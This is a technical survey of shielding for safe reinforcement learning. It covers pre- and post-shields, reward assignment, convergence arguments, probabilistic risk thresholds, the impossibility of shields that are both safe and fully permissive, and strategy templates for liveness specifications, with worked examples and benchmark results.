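The correct target is 6.7, because the shielded car can earn at most 3 at distance 9. Under the last rule, the starting value of 10 never changes, so the agent keeps choosing to hold, the shield keeps overruling it, and the agent overestimates the states leading to distance 9. Taking the maximum over allowed actions only, as masking does, would correct the target. Starting all values at 0 would also correct it, but there is no such easy fix with a neural network, because its estimate for an action it has never learned about can be anything.

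Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed. A benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), suggests otherwise for at least some shields. They trained a simulated drone to hover despite disturbances, using five algorithms, including DQN and two versions of PPO, with ten random seeds each. When the safeguard replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, assigning the reward to the executed action lowered performance compared with assigning it to the action the agent had proposed. Assigning it to the executed action helped only when the safeguard projected unsafe actions onto the set of safe ones. Adding a penalty to the proposed action's reward worked best in both cases and led to the fewest interventions.

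One likely reason is that PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, which learns from the outcomes of actions chosen by its current policy. Training data that include the shield's actions no longer match that policy. DQN is *off-policy* and can learn from actions chosen in any way. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect the executed-action rule to suit off-policy algorithms better, but their main comparison of the rules averages over both kinds of algorithm.

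In the same benchmark, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. This is weak evidence about pre-shields that list a few discrete actions, because Krasowski and colleagues tested continuous actions with a new form of masking they had devised. It maps the whole range of actions into a box of safe ones, which can exclude many safe actions outside the box.

### Ranked lists of actions

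A post-shield interferes less if the agent submits a ranking of several actions instead of just one. In the design by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action. It chooses an action itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

Suppose the car can accelerate again, and at distance 9 the agent submits the list "accelerate, hold". Both actions are unsafe, so the shield brakes. The agent can update three values after this single step, one for each rejected action and one for braking. If the list contained every action, the shield would never have to choose one itself, and the result would be the same as with a pre-shield whose agent takes its favourite allowed action.

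### Why the shield stays on after training

An agent that trained with a shield may never have learned to be safe without it. In the example, if both actions get the same reward, holding speed and braking tie at 3, and an unshielded car that holds its speed at distance 9 goes over the cliff. Penalizing the unsafe action gives the agent a reason to brake, but only in states where it has tried that action. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to remain active under either reward rule.

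*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with a game in which two snakes compete. Agents with a shield earned more reward during training than agents without one. But once the shield was removed, the agents that had trained without it clearly did better and broke the safety rule less often. The shielded agents learned more when they received a reward of −100 for each action the shield blocked, even though they could not have taken those actions.

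Removing the shield does not always reduce the reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents that lost their shield after 1,000 episodes continued to earn more than agents that had never had one. Removing the shield gradually worked better, almost matching a permanent shield. Rewards in these tasks were rare, and the shield had helped the agents find them. However, only a permanent shield guaranteed safety.

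Adding a shield only after training has a different disadvantage. The shield can correct an unsafe strategy, but its corrections interfere with a plan that the agent made without them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined this approach and called it "post-shielding", although in this report's terms a post-shield can also be active during training. In one task, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. Even with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball come to rest and only 1 for each hit, the agent did not learn a safe strategy without a shield. Across several case studies, agents that had trained with the shield performed better than agents that received it only after training.

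### Does learning still converge?

Tabular Q-learning converges to the best policy if the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this result still applies with a shield, even though the shield changes what the agent's actions do, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP.

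A state of this combined MDP is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and a shield state. With a pre-shield, the only other change is that each pair has fewer actions. With a post-shield, all actions remain, but an unsafe one has the effect of its replacement. Let P(s′ | s, b) be the probability that action b leads from s to s′, and let ρ(b | s, q, a) be the probability that the shield executes b when the agent chooses a. The new probabilities are

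P′(s′ | (s, q), a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s, q, a) · P(s′ | s, b).

If a is safe, ρ assigns it probability 1, so the shield leaves the action unchanged. The shield's current state, the executed action and what the shield observes determine its next state. Any algorithm that converges on every MDP therefore also converges on the shielded MDP.

The learner can treat the pair (s, q) as the state only if it observes q. Suppose the agent that runs the water tank observes only the water level. At 50 litres, "open" opens the valve if it has been closed for three seconds, but does nothing if the valve closed one second ago, because the shield keeps it closed. Q-learning would average these different results as if they came from the same state, and the average would shift whenever the agent's behaviour changed how often each case occurred. The convergence proof no longer applies, and even the best policy that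 uses only the water level may get less reward than one that also uses the valve's timing. This problem does not arise for the car at the cliff, because its distance and speed already determine which actions are safe.

The probabilities ρ also have to stay the same over time. Suppose the shield replaced an unsafe "accelerate" with whichever safe action currently had the highest Q-value. Early in training, this might be braking, and later it might be holding. The agent's estimate of the value of accelerating would then be out of date, because it was learned when the shield substituted braking. Shields that change in strictness during training or are repeatedly rebuilt from new data cause the same problem. If the changes eventually stop, the argument applies from that point on.

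An agent whose learning converges can still end up with a poor policy, because the shield might have removed the best safe actions. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the best return under a safeguard equals the best return of any safe policy if the safeguard is *perfect*, meaning that it changes an action exactly when the action could lead out of the winning region. This holds because a perfect safeguard, like the most permissive shield, allows every safe policy and no unsafe one.

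The theorem requires that the safeguard and the environment stay fixed over time, rewards are bounded, and every episode starts in a safe state. The same safeguard must also remain in place after training. A shield computed from a coarse model is usually not perfect in this sense. For example, the water-tank shield with 10-litre bands forbids opening the valve at 60 litres, although opening it is safe up to 93 litres, and training cannot recover the reward the agent loses as a result.

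The argument extends an algorithm's existing convergence guarantee to the shielded problem, but DQN and similar deep learning algorithms have no general convergence guarantee. The safety guarantee still holds because it does not depend on what the agent learns. The argument also does not establish how fast the agent will learn, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

### The first experiments

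Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks.

| Task | Learner | What the shield prevented | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid | Q-learning with a table | Hitting walls, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s |
| 15-by-9 grid | Q-learning with a table | Hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| Driving around a block | DQN | Hitting walls | 2 s |
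| Seaquest, an Atari game | DQN | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early | Not reported |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm | Overflow, running dry, or switching the valve too often | Under 1 s |

In both grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe moves never reached the maximum reward. An unshielded robot with ordinary penalties reached it, as did a robot with a post-shield and a ranking of three actions.

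On the larger grid, the only shielded robot to find the best path was the one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. The others, which submitted one action or received penalties, learned a worse path. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain this, but a penalty may have kept the robot away from places where the shield often intervened, even if the best path passed close to them. Krasowski and colleagues later found that penalties helped, so the effect probably depends on the task and the size of the penalty.

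In the driving task, a car moved 3 pixels per step on a map of 480 by 480 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees at a time. The network received the car's position and heading, but the shield needed only the sides on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the test.

Seaquest was the most complex of the five. The agent controlled a submarine and saw only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations but did not affect the score. In the water tank, every agent found the best policy, and those with a shield found it much sooner.

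These results show that shields can work with several learning algorithms, including some that use neural networks. They are weaker evidence about learning speed. The shields for the grids were built from exact models, the one for Seaquest used information that a real submarine might not have, and the published learning curves average over an unstated number of runs.

### When shields speed up learning

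Later experiments suggest that a shield speeds up learning most when the agent would otherwise waste much of its training on dangerous behaviour. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated robot car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one, the car received more reward the faster it drove around a circle inside a walled square. In the other, it had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. They used a safeguard much like a predictive safety filter, rather than a synthesized shield. It overrode any action after which the car could not stop safely.

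The car with this safeguard had no violations in five runs of either task. In the circle task, where maximizing reward brings an unshielded car close to the walls, the car with the safeguard learned much faster and ended with a higher return than the unshielded one. In the other task, where a direct route to the goal is often safe, the safeguard made little difference to learning.

A shield can also make training slower overall. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds its shield from observations during training. Its method usually needed about as many episodes as unshielded learning, and more in some tasks. It also took much longer to run, mainly because constructing the shields took time. Computing a shield once in advance avoids this repeated construction.

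A shield that is too strict can lower the agent's final reward. In a 2025 demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to fly past some buildings to deliver a package, and in each cell the wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course. One shield allowed no risk of a collision within the next 20 steps, and two others allowed risks of 3 and 5 percent. With the strictest shield, the drone took a long way round and ended with a lower reward. The other two let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone flew. With these two shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with either the strictest shield or no shield.

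Könighofer and colleagues also warn that an agent can learn something useful from unsafe states, such as how its actions work in general. A restrictive shield prevents this experience. In a simulator, where a crash does no damage, this can be a reason to train without a shield, although the agent then has to cope with one when deployed.

### Current tools

For years, users of shields had to write much of the software that connects a shield to a learning algorithm. Tempest, a tool for computing shields in environments that involve chance, produced a lookup table that users had to parse themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, June 2026) presented TempestPy, a Python library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

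The user supplies a model of the environment in the PRISM modelling language, a safety property and a limit on the acceptable risk. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state of the model. The user also writes a function that maps each observation to a model state, for example by rounding a position to the nearest grid cell. A few more lines of code wrap the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. The post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but the pre-shield needs one that accepts action masks, such as MaskablePPO from Stable-Baselines3.

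By default, the pre-shield offers the least risky actions when no action meets the limit. The user of a post-shield chooses how to replace unsafe actions. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Choosing by Q-value disturbs the agent's plans least, but the replacement then changes as the agent learns, so the convergence argument does not apply.

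Writing the model remains the hardest part. To make it easier to start, Pranger and Könighofer also published MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery floors and opponents. The software generates the PRISM model from these worlds automatically. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the model from sampled transitions before building the shield.

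Pranger and Könighofer compared MaskablePPO, restricted by a pre-shield, to ordinary PPO without a shield, averaging over five runs. In the first grid world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10 percent chance of slipping sideways. Shields with risk limits of 1 percent and 0.1 percent led to high rewards early in training and few falls into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. In the second world, an opponent tried to catch the agent, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

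Both tests used the pre-shield, so they do not show how much a post-shield's replacements would bias learning. Pranger and Könighofer also do not report computing times. TempestPy computes the risks once, before training, and then only looks them up, so most of the computing time should be spent at the start. That initial computation lists every state of the model individually, which restricts the tool to small state spaces for now.

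## Setting a risk threshold when absolute safety is impossible

A safety game treats the environment as an opponent that does the worst thing the model permits. This makes the shield too restrictive when the worst thing is possible but rare. Suppose the brakes of the car at the cliff sometimes fail, leaving its speed unchanged for one step. In the game, the environment can make the brakes fail at every step. A moving car is then outside the winning region, however far it is from the edge, so the shield allows the car only to stay parked.

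Sensors and other vehicles cause the same problem. Könighofer and colleagues describe a drone that cannot rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly. A model without faults would be too optimistic, and one in which sensors always fail would be too pessimistic to produce a useful shield. Könighofer and colleagues therefore return to the MDP, in which faults happen with known probabilities. The designer sets a limit on risk, and a *probabilistic shield* blocks actions whose risk exceeds it.

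### Computing the risk of an action

The risk of an action is the lowest probability of a violation within the next h steps that the agent can still achieve after taking it. This definition assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from the next step on.

Write V(s, h) for the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps of state s, and R(s, a, h) for the risk if the agent starts with action a. Then:

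- V(s, h) = 1 if s is unsafe.
- V(s, 0) = 0 if s is safe.
- R(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′.
- V(s, h) = the smallest R(s, a, h) over all actions a, if s is safe and h is at least 1.

The algorithm computes V for zero steps, then for one step, and so on. According to Könighofer and colleagues, this takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

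Suppose the car moves at speed 1 and its brakes fail 10 percent of the time. Four states are enough near the edge: moving at distance 2, moving at distance 1, stopped, and over the edge. The car can hold its speed, which moves it one cell, or brake, which stops it unless the brakes fail, in which case it also moves one cell. A stopped car stays where it is.

| Steps considered | Brake at distance 1 | Hold at distance 1 | Brake at distance 2 | Hold at distance 2 |
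|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 or more | 10% | 100% | 1% | 10% |

Braking at distance 2 has a 1 percent risk because the brakes have to fail twice (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Holding speed there takes the car to distance 1, where the lowest achievable risk is 10 percent. With a horizon of one step, both actions at distance 2 seem risk-free because the car cannot reach the edge that soon.

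### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold allows every action whose risk is at most a fixed number ε. With ε = 5 percent, the shield makes the car brake at distance 2. But if the brakes fail, the car reaches distance 1, where even braking has a risk of 10 percent, so the shield can't allow any action. This cannot happen with a correct shield in a safety game, because the system never leaves the winning region. A shield with an absolute threshold therefore needs a fallback, such as the least risky action available.

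Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold instead, which compares each action with the safest one in the same state. The shield allows action a if

δ · R(s, a, h) ≤ V(s, h),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of actions, and the lowest achievable risk is the same with the shield as without it.

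A ratio can give strange results when the risks are high or when the safest action has no risk. With δ = 0.1, the shield lets the car hold its speed at distance 2, where this raises the risk from 1 to 10 percent. Because the ratio is the same, it also lets the car hold its speed at distance 1, where this raises the risk from 10 to 100 percent. When the safest action has no risk, the shield forbids every action that has any, unless δ is 0. A car parked at distance 3 could then never move off, since staying parked has no risk and moving off has a risk of 1 percent.

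An additive threshold avoids both problems in this example. If the shield allows up to 5 percentage points more than the lowest risk, the parked car may move off, but the moving car has to brake at both distances.

### Experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse robots

Jansen and colleagues tested relative thresholds on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They first watched the ghosts in small mazes and counted their moves, grouped by Pac-Man's approximate position. If a ghost at a junction went north in 70 of 100 cases, the model gives that move a probability of 0.7. Such estimates can be wrong. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates them and recomputes the shield while the agent explores.

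The shield's model contained the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts but not the dots, which do not affect safety. This reduced one maze from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. The shield considered the next 10 steps. The preprint of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), gives average results over 300 training games:

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Time to compute the shield |
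|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 min |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 min |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 61 min |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 h |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but Pac-Man never won with four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that ghosts can surround Pac-Man in ways that a shield with a 10-step horizon does not prevent. Their method of computing the risk from each ghost separately and then combining the results may be another cause. It can underestimate the risk, for example when Pac-Man is in a corridor between two ghosts and could escape from either one alone but not from both.

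In the other experiment, a forklift had to avoid other forklifts in narrow warehouse corridors. It completed 16 percent of its runs without a shield, 31 percent with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71 percent with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding more crossings had little further effect.

### Choosing the horizon

A small risk at every step becomes a large one over a long run. If the risk stays at 0.1 percent per step, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Over 10,000 steps it is more than 99.99 percent. Over an infinite horizon it is 1 whatever action is chosen, so no threshold could separate good actions from bad ones.

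This is why probabilistic shields usually have a finite horizon. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing it on the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in an estimated model accumulate over long horizons. An infinite horizon can still work if the system can reach a state with no further risk, as the car does when it stops.

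Too short a horizon hides dangers, as with the car at distance 2. This problem affects *probabilistic logic shielding*, a method that needs no complete model of the environment but typically considers only one or a few steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to *options*, which are courses of action lasting several steps. A network trained on the one-step risks estimates whether a whole option will end safely. In the paper's navigation tests, this made training considerably safer than step-by-step shielding did, with equal task performance.

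### How permitted risks add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of five states, S0 to S4. In each state, action A leads safely to the next state, while action B leads there with probability 0.9 and to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the probability of a violation within four steps to 10 percent, so the agent may take B at most once.

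Suppose the agent took B in S0 and nothing went wrong. The shield must now allow or block B in S1. If it checks only whether safety is still achievable from S1, it allows B, because the agent could take A from then on and the risk would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 percent. It allows B in S2 and S3 for the same reason.

| State | Risk of B, as the shield computes it | Probability of a violation so far if the agent always takes B |
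|---|---|---|
| S0 | 10% | 10% |
| S1 | 10% | 19% |
| S2 | 10% | 27.1% |
| S3 | 10% | 34.4% |

The total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, more than three times the limit. Each calculation assumes that the agent will be careful from the next step on, but the agent takes a risk at every step.

Könighofer and colleagues nevertheless define probabilistic shields this way. The shield could instead forbid B everywhere. That works in this chain, but in other models the same rule can leave the agent with no action even though safe policies exist. The shield could also remember earlier risks and forbid B in S1 if the agent took it in S0. Könighofer and colleagues object that shields with this kind of memory tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of earlier risks that did no harm.

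To remember earlier risks, a shield can keep a budget q, the highest probability of a violation that it may still allow from the current state. If the agent takes B and survives, its new budget q′ must satisfy

0.1 + 0.9 · q′ ≤ q.

If q starts at 10 percent, q′ is 0 and the agent can only take A. With a starting limit of 19 percent, q′ would be 10 percent, enough to take B once more. With a limit of 15 percent, q′ would be about 5.6 percent, so the agent could take B in the next step only by choosing at random, with a probability of at most 56 percent.

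Using a budget requires memory, because the allowed actions now depend on the budget as well as the state, and the budget can be any number between 0 and 1. It also restricts the agent more. The shield without memory allows all 16 sequences of four actions, while the shield with a 10 percent budget allows only the 5 that contain B at most once. In this example, the other 11 all exceed the limit, so the budget blocks no sequence that meets it. When an action can lead to several states, however, the shield also has to divide the budget among them.

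### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this division creates an unavoidable conflict between safety and permissiveness. They call a shield *safe* if it keeps every policy within the limit on total risk, and *permissive* if it never changes the choices of a policy that already stays within the limit. When the limit is zero, the ordinary shield from a safety game is both. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states for which no shield is both.

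In their proof for a limit of 50 percent, chance sends a car down the left or the right road with equal probability. On each road, the agent can drive carefully, which is safe, or recklessly, which always ends in a crash. A policy that is reckless on only one road, whether left or right, has a total risk of 50 percent and meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both roads always crashes.

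When the car is on the left road and the agent chooses to drive recklessly, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the choice, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the choice, it has to block reckless driving on the right, which interferes with the other policy that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues propose two simple shields that each give up one of the guarantees. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever chance did not take it. It keeps a running total of

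(probability of the run so far) × (risk of the agent's choice − lowest possible risk),

and allows choices until the total exceeds the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. In the chain from S0 to S4, taking B in S0 adds 0.1, and taking it again in S1 would add 0.9 × 0.1, for a total of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. At the fork, though, reckless driving adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on either road. The shield allows it on both, and the total risk is 100 percent.

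The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on the paths that chance did not select. It is safe, but at the fork it blocks reckless driving on both roads. In the experiments it was about as strict as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

*Saturated* shields lie between these extremes. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. One saturated shield for the fork allows reckless driving only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third allows it on each road with a probability of at most one half. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but a model usually has many, so someone has to choose among them.

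Their practical method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a record of choices the agent wanted to make and adds each one to the shield if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The order matters because an early addition can use up risk that a more useful choice needs later. An *offline* version uses an existing record, while an *online* version adds choices after each episode. Adding them during an episode would be unsafe because the shield could then allow the risk on whichever road the car happened to take.

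Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models with 15 to about 87,000 states. The table gives two results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. "Classical" means the shield that allows only the safest actions, and "additive" means a memoryless shield with an additive threshold.

| Shield | Drone, limit 20%: total risk | Drone: choices allowed | Power management, limit 1%: total risk | Power management: choices allowed |
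|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all | 47.9% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Additive | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% | 1.0% | 79.2% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| Offline, without memory of the run | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0.9% | 79.4% |

The offline shield used almost exactly its available risk, and for the drone it allowed three times as many choices as the classical shield. In the power-management task, memory made hardly any difference. The new shields were not always better. With a drone that moved at random and a risk limit of 20 percent, the additive shield allowed 83.9 percent of choices at a total risk of 5.2 percent, while the offline shield allowed only 72.2 percent.

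Tracking the history of each run made the shields slower and increased their memory use. In the drone model with 1,859 states, the online shield handled about 700 queries per second and added 432 megabytes of memory, while the classical shield handled 2,700 queries per second and added less than 2 megabytes.

### Letting the agent divide the budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the conflict by giving the agent more to decide. They add the remaining budget q to each state. When the agent acts, it also has to assign a budget q(s′) to every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

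- Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q, so the average of the new budgets does not exceed the old one, and
- q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′.

At the fork, the agent has to divide the budget before it knows which road it will take. It can assign 100 percent to the left and nothing to the right, the reverse, or 50 percent to each. This gives the shield the information it lacks in the proof by Heck and colleagues, so it can allow either policy that meets the limit. But the agent has to learn to set budgets, so one cannot simply attach this shield to a finished policy.

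Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that depends only on the current state and budget keeps the total risk within the limit. If β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. If β is approximate, the reward approaches this optimum as the approximation improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

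The bound β must not be lower than the true risk. The usual way to compute risks over an infinite horizon starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping early gives values that are too low, and a shield that relied on them could let the risk exceed the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an algorithm that also computes upper bounds. Their guarantee covers the whole run, however long, but it assumes that the designer knows all the probabilities relevant to safety. *ProSh* (2025) drops this assumption by learning the risks from experience. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned estimates are, and the theory covers only deterministic environments.

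Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on six small tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, with limits between 0.1 and 5 percent. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and earned clearly more reward than two standard methods that learn to respect a cost limit. It learned somewhat more slowly than an agent with no safety constraint, and much more slowly in two tasks where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous. They expect the larger set of states and actions to slow learning in general.

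### Recognizing a bad threshold

Before training, a designer can compute the lowest achievable risk from the starting state. If that risk exceeds the limit for the whole run, no shield can meet the limit.

The designer can also compute the *highest* probability of a violation that an agent could cause while taking only allowed actions. Jansen and colleagues note that model checking can compute both the worst case and the best case. In the chain from S0 to S4, a threshold of 10 percent per action gives a worst case of 34.4 percent, and a threshold of 9 percent gives 0 because it forbids B. No threshold in between gives a worst case of 10 percent, so a designer who wants to allow that much risk needs a shield with memory.

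A threshold that has no effect is another warning sign. In the power-management task of Heck and colleagues, the additive shield allowed every choice at limits of 1, 5 and 20 percent, and the greedy agent's risk stayed at 47.9 percent. For the greedy drone, the shield allowed 21.1 percent of choices at limits of 1 and 5 percent, hardly more than the classical shield, but 100 percent at a limit of 20 percent. Comparing the share of allowed choices with the shares under no shield and under the classical shield reveals such jumps.

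If the shield often uses its fallback, either the threshold is too strict for the states the agent reaches, or the shield intervenes too late, possibly because its horizon is too short. The designer can double the horizon and check whether the shield then forbids actions it used to allow, such as holding speed at distance 2.

A strict threshold can also reduce reward, as it did for the delivery drone that took a long way round when its shield allowed no risk. Jansen and colleagues loosen the shield whenever the agent stops making progress and tighten it again when progress resumes. But an agent can stop making progress because every way forward is dangerous, so the designer should recompute the worst-case risk for the loosest setting the shield can reach.

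## Enforcing liveness, real-valued and timed specifications

Suppose a robot can stay at its workbench or go to its charger, and the only rule is that it must eventually go to the charger. The basic shield, which allows every action that keeps the system in the winning region, never blocks this robot's actions. However long the robot has stayed at the workbench, it can still go to the charger later, so staying keeps it in the winning region. If it stays forever, it breaks the rule without taking a forbidden action.

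A shield could instead limit the robot to some number of stays, but there is no most permissive limit, as in the two-state example of Wen and colleagues. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) defines one strategy as more permissive than another if it allows all of the other's plays and at least one more. By this definition, a limit of 11 stays is more permissive than a limit of 10, 12 is more permissive than 11, and so on.

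### Deadlines and what they cost

The usual repair is to pick a limit anyway, such as "go within 256 steps", because a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. But the specification automaton then has to count steps, which makes it larger. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues measured the cost for several patterns that engineers often use in specifications:

| Rule | Deadline in steps | Automaton states | Synthesis time | Gates |
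|---|---|---|---|---|
| p eventually occurs | 256 | 259 | 33 s | 134 |
| If q ever occurs, p occurs then or later | 64 | 67 | 0.37 s | 349 |
| The same | 256 | 259 | 34 s | 890 |
| Whenever q occurs without r, p occurs before r does | 12 | 14 | 5.4 s | 2,901 |
| The same | 14 | 16 | 38 s | 6,020 |
| The same | 16 | 18 | 377 s | 13,140 |

Shields for the first two rules remained practical to synthesize even with long deadlines. For the last rule, raising the deadline from 12 to 16 steps made synthesis 70 times slower and the circuit four and a half times larger. If the time kept growing tenfold for every two steps, a deadline of 20 would take about ten hours. Bloem and colleagues had not optimized their tool and saw room for improvement, so lower figures may be possible. As with the AMBA guarantees, the number of automaton states is a poor guide to synthesis time, since the shield that took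 longest to synthesize came from an automaton with only 18 states.

A deadline also changes the rule. The shield overrides a robot that would have gone at step 257, even though that robot obeys the original rule. Loosening the deadline reduces this interference but makes the game larger, as in the grid experiments of Wen and colleagues.

For some liveness rules, a shield can't guarantee any deadline. Suppose the charger is behind a door that opens with probability one half each time the robot tries it. If the robot keeps trying, it will eventually get in with probability 1. But any number of tries in a row could fail, with a probability of about one in a million for 20 tries. A safety game lets the environment keep the door shut indefinitely, so every deadline is unrealizable.

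### Strategy templates

The alternative is to enforce liveness without a deadline. Research on this covers the *ω-regular* properties, the properties that a finite automaton reading an infinite trace can recognize. They include everything LTL can express. An algorithm can turn any of them into a *parity game*, in which every state has a number called its colour and the system wins if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, giving the charger colour 2 and every other state colour 1 requires the robot to visit its charger infinitely often. A requirement to visit some set of states infinitely often is a *Büchi objective*.

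Ashwani Anand, Satya Prakash Nayak and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck use *strategy templates* to describe infinitely many winning strategies at once in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*. A template places three kinds of restriction on the system's moves:

- The system may never take an *unsafe* move.
- It may take a *co-live* move only finitely often.
- If it visits the starting states of a *live group* infinitely often, it must also take moves from that group infinitely often.

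For the robot at its workbench, the move to the charger is a live group by itself. The template allows the robot to stay any number of times before each trip, as long as it always goes eventually. Co-live moves express rules about what must eventually stop. For example, if the robot must eventually stop using a corridor, the moves into it are co-live.

For a Büchi objective, the algorithm first computes the winning region and marks every move out of it as unsafe. It then works backwards from the goal, finding the states from which the play reaches the goal whatever either player does. It makes the system's moves into those states a live group, adds the starting states of these moves to the goal, and repeats until it has covered the winning region. The running time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of moves. For general parity games, the worst-case running time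 is exponential in the number of colours, as it is for the standard algorithm that computes a single strategy.

Templates with live groups can still exclude some winning strategies. Suppose the robot can reach the charger directly or through a gate, where a guard either lets it through or sends it back. The template requires the direct move infinitely often, because the robot cannot rely on the guard. But the robot could also win by trying the gate first and taking the direct route only after the guard has sent it back. If the guard always lets it through, this robot never makes the direct move and so violates the template, even though it always reaches the charger. More complicated templates can capture every winning strategy, but Anand, Nayak and Schmuck argue that these take longer to compute and exclude more solutions when a designer combines several objectives.

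Their own templates are easy to combine. To add an objective, the algorithm computes a template for it and merges that with the existing one. This can create a conflict, for example when a state's only live move is also co-live. The algorithm then requires the system to visit that state only finitely often and computes the templates again. In principle, it can miss states from which the system could win, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games. Templates also help when a motor or other actuator fails, because the system can often switch to another permitted move without solving the game again.

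### From a template to a shield

A template does not determine when a shield should intervene, so the shield needs an additional rule. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses one that gradually changes the probabilities of the agent's actions. Its shield is a post-shield for a policy that has finished learning and assigns each action a probability. The shield needs the graph of possible moves but not the transition probabilities or the rewards.

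Let μ(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in the current state. The shield replaces it with

- 0, if a is unsafe,
- μ(a) − γ · (number of times the agent has taken a), if a is co-live,
- μ(a) + γ · (number of visits to the live group's starting states since the agent last took one of its moves), if a belongs to a live group.

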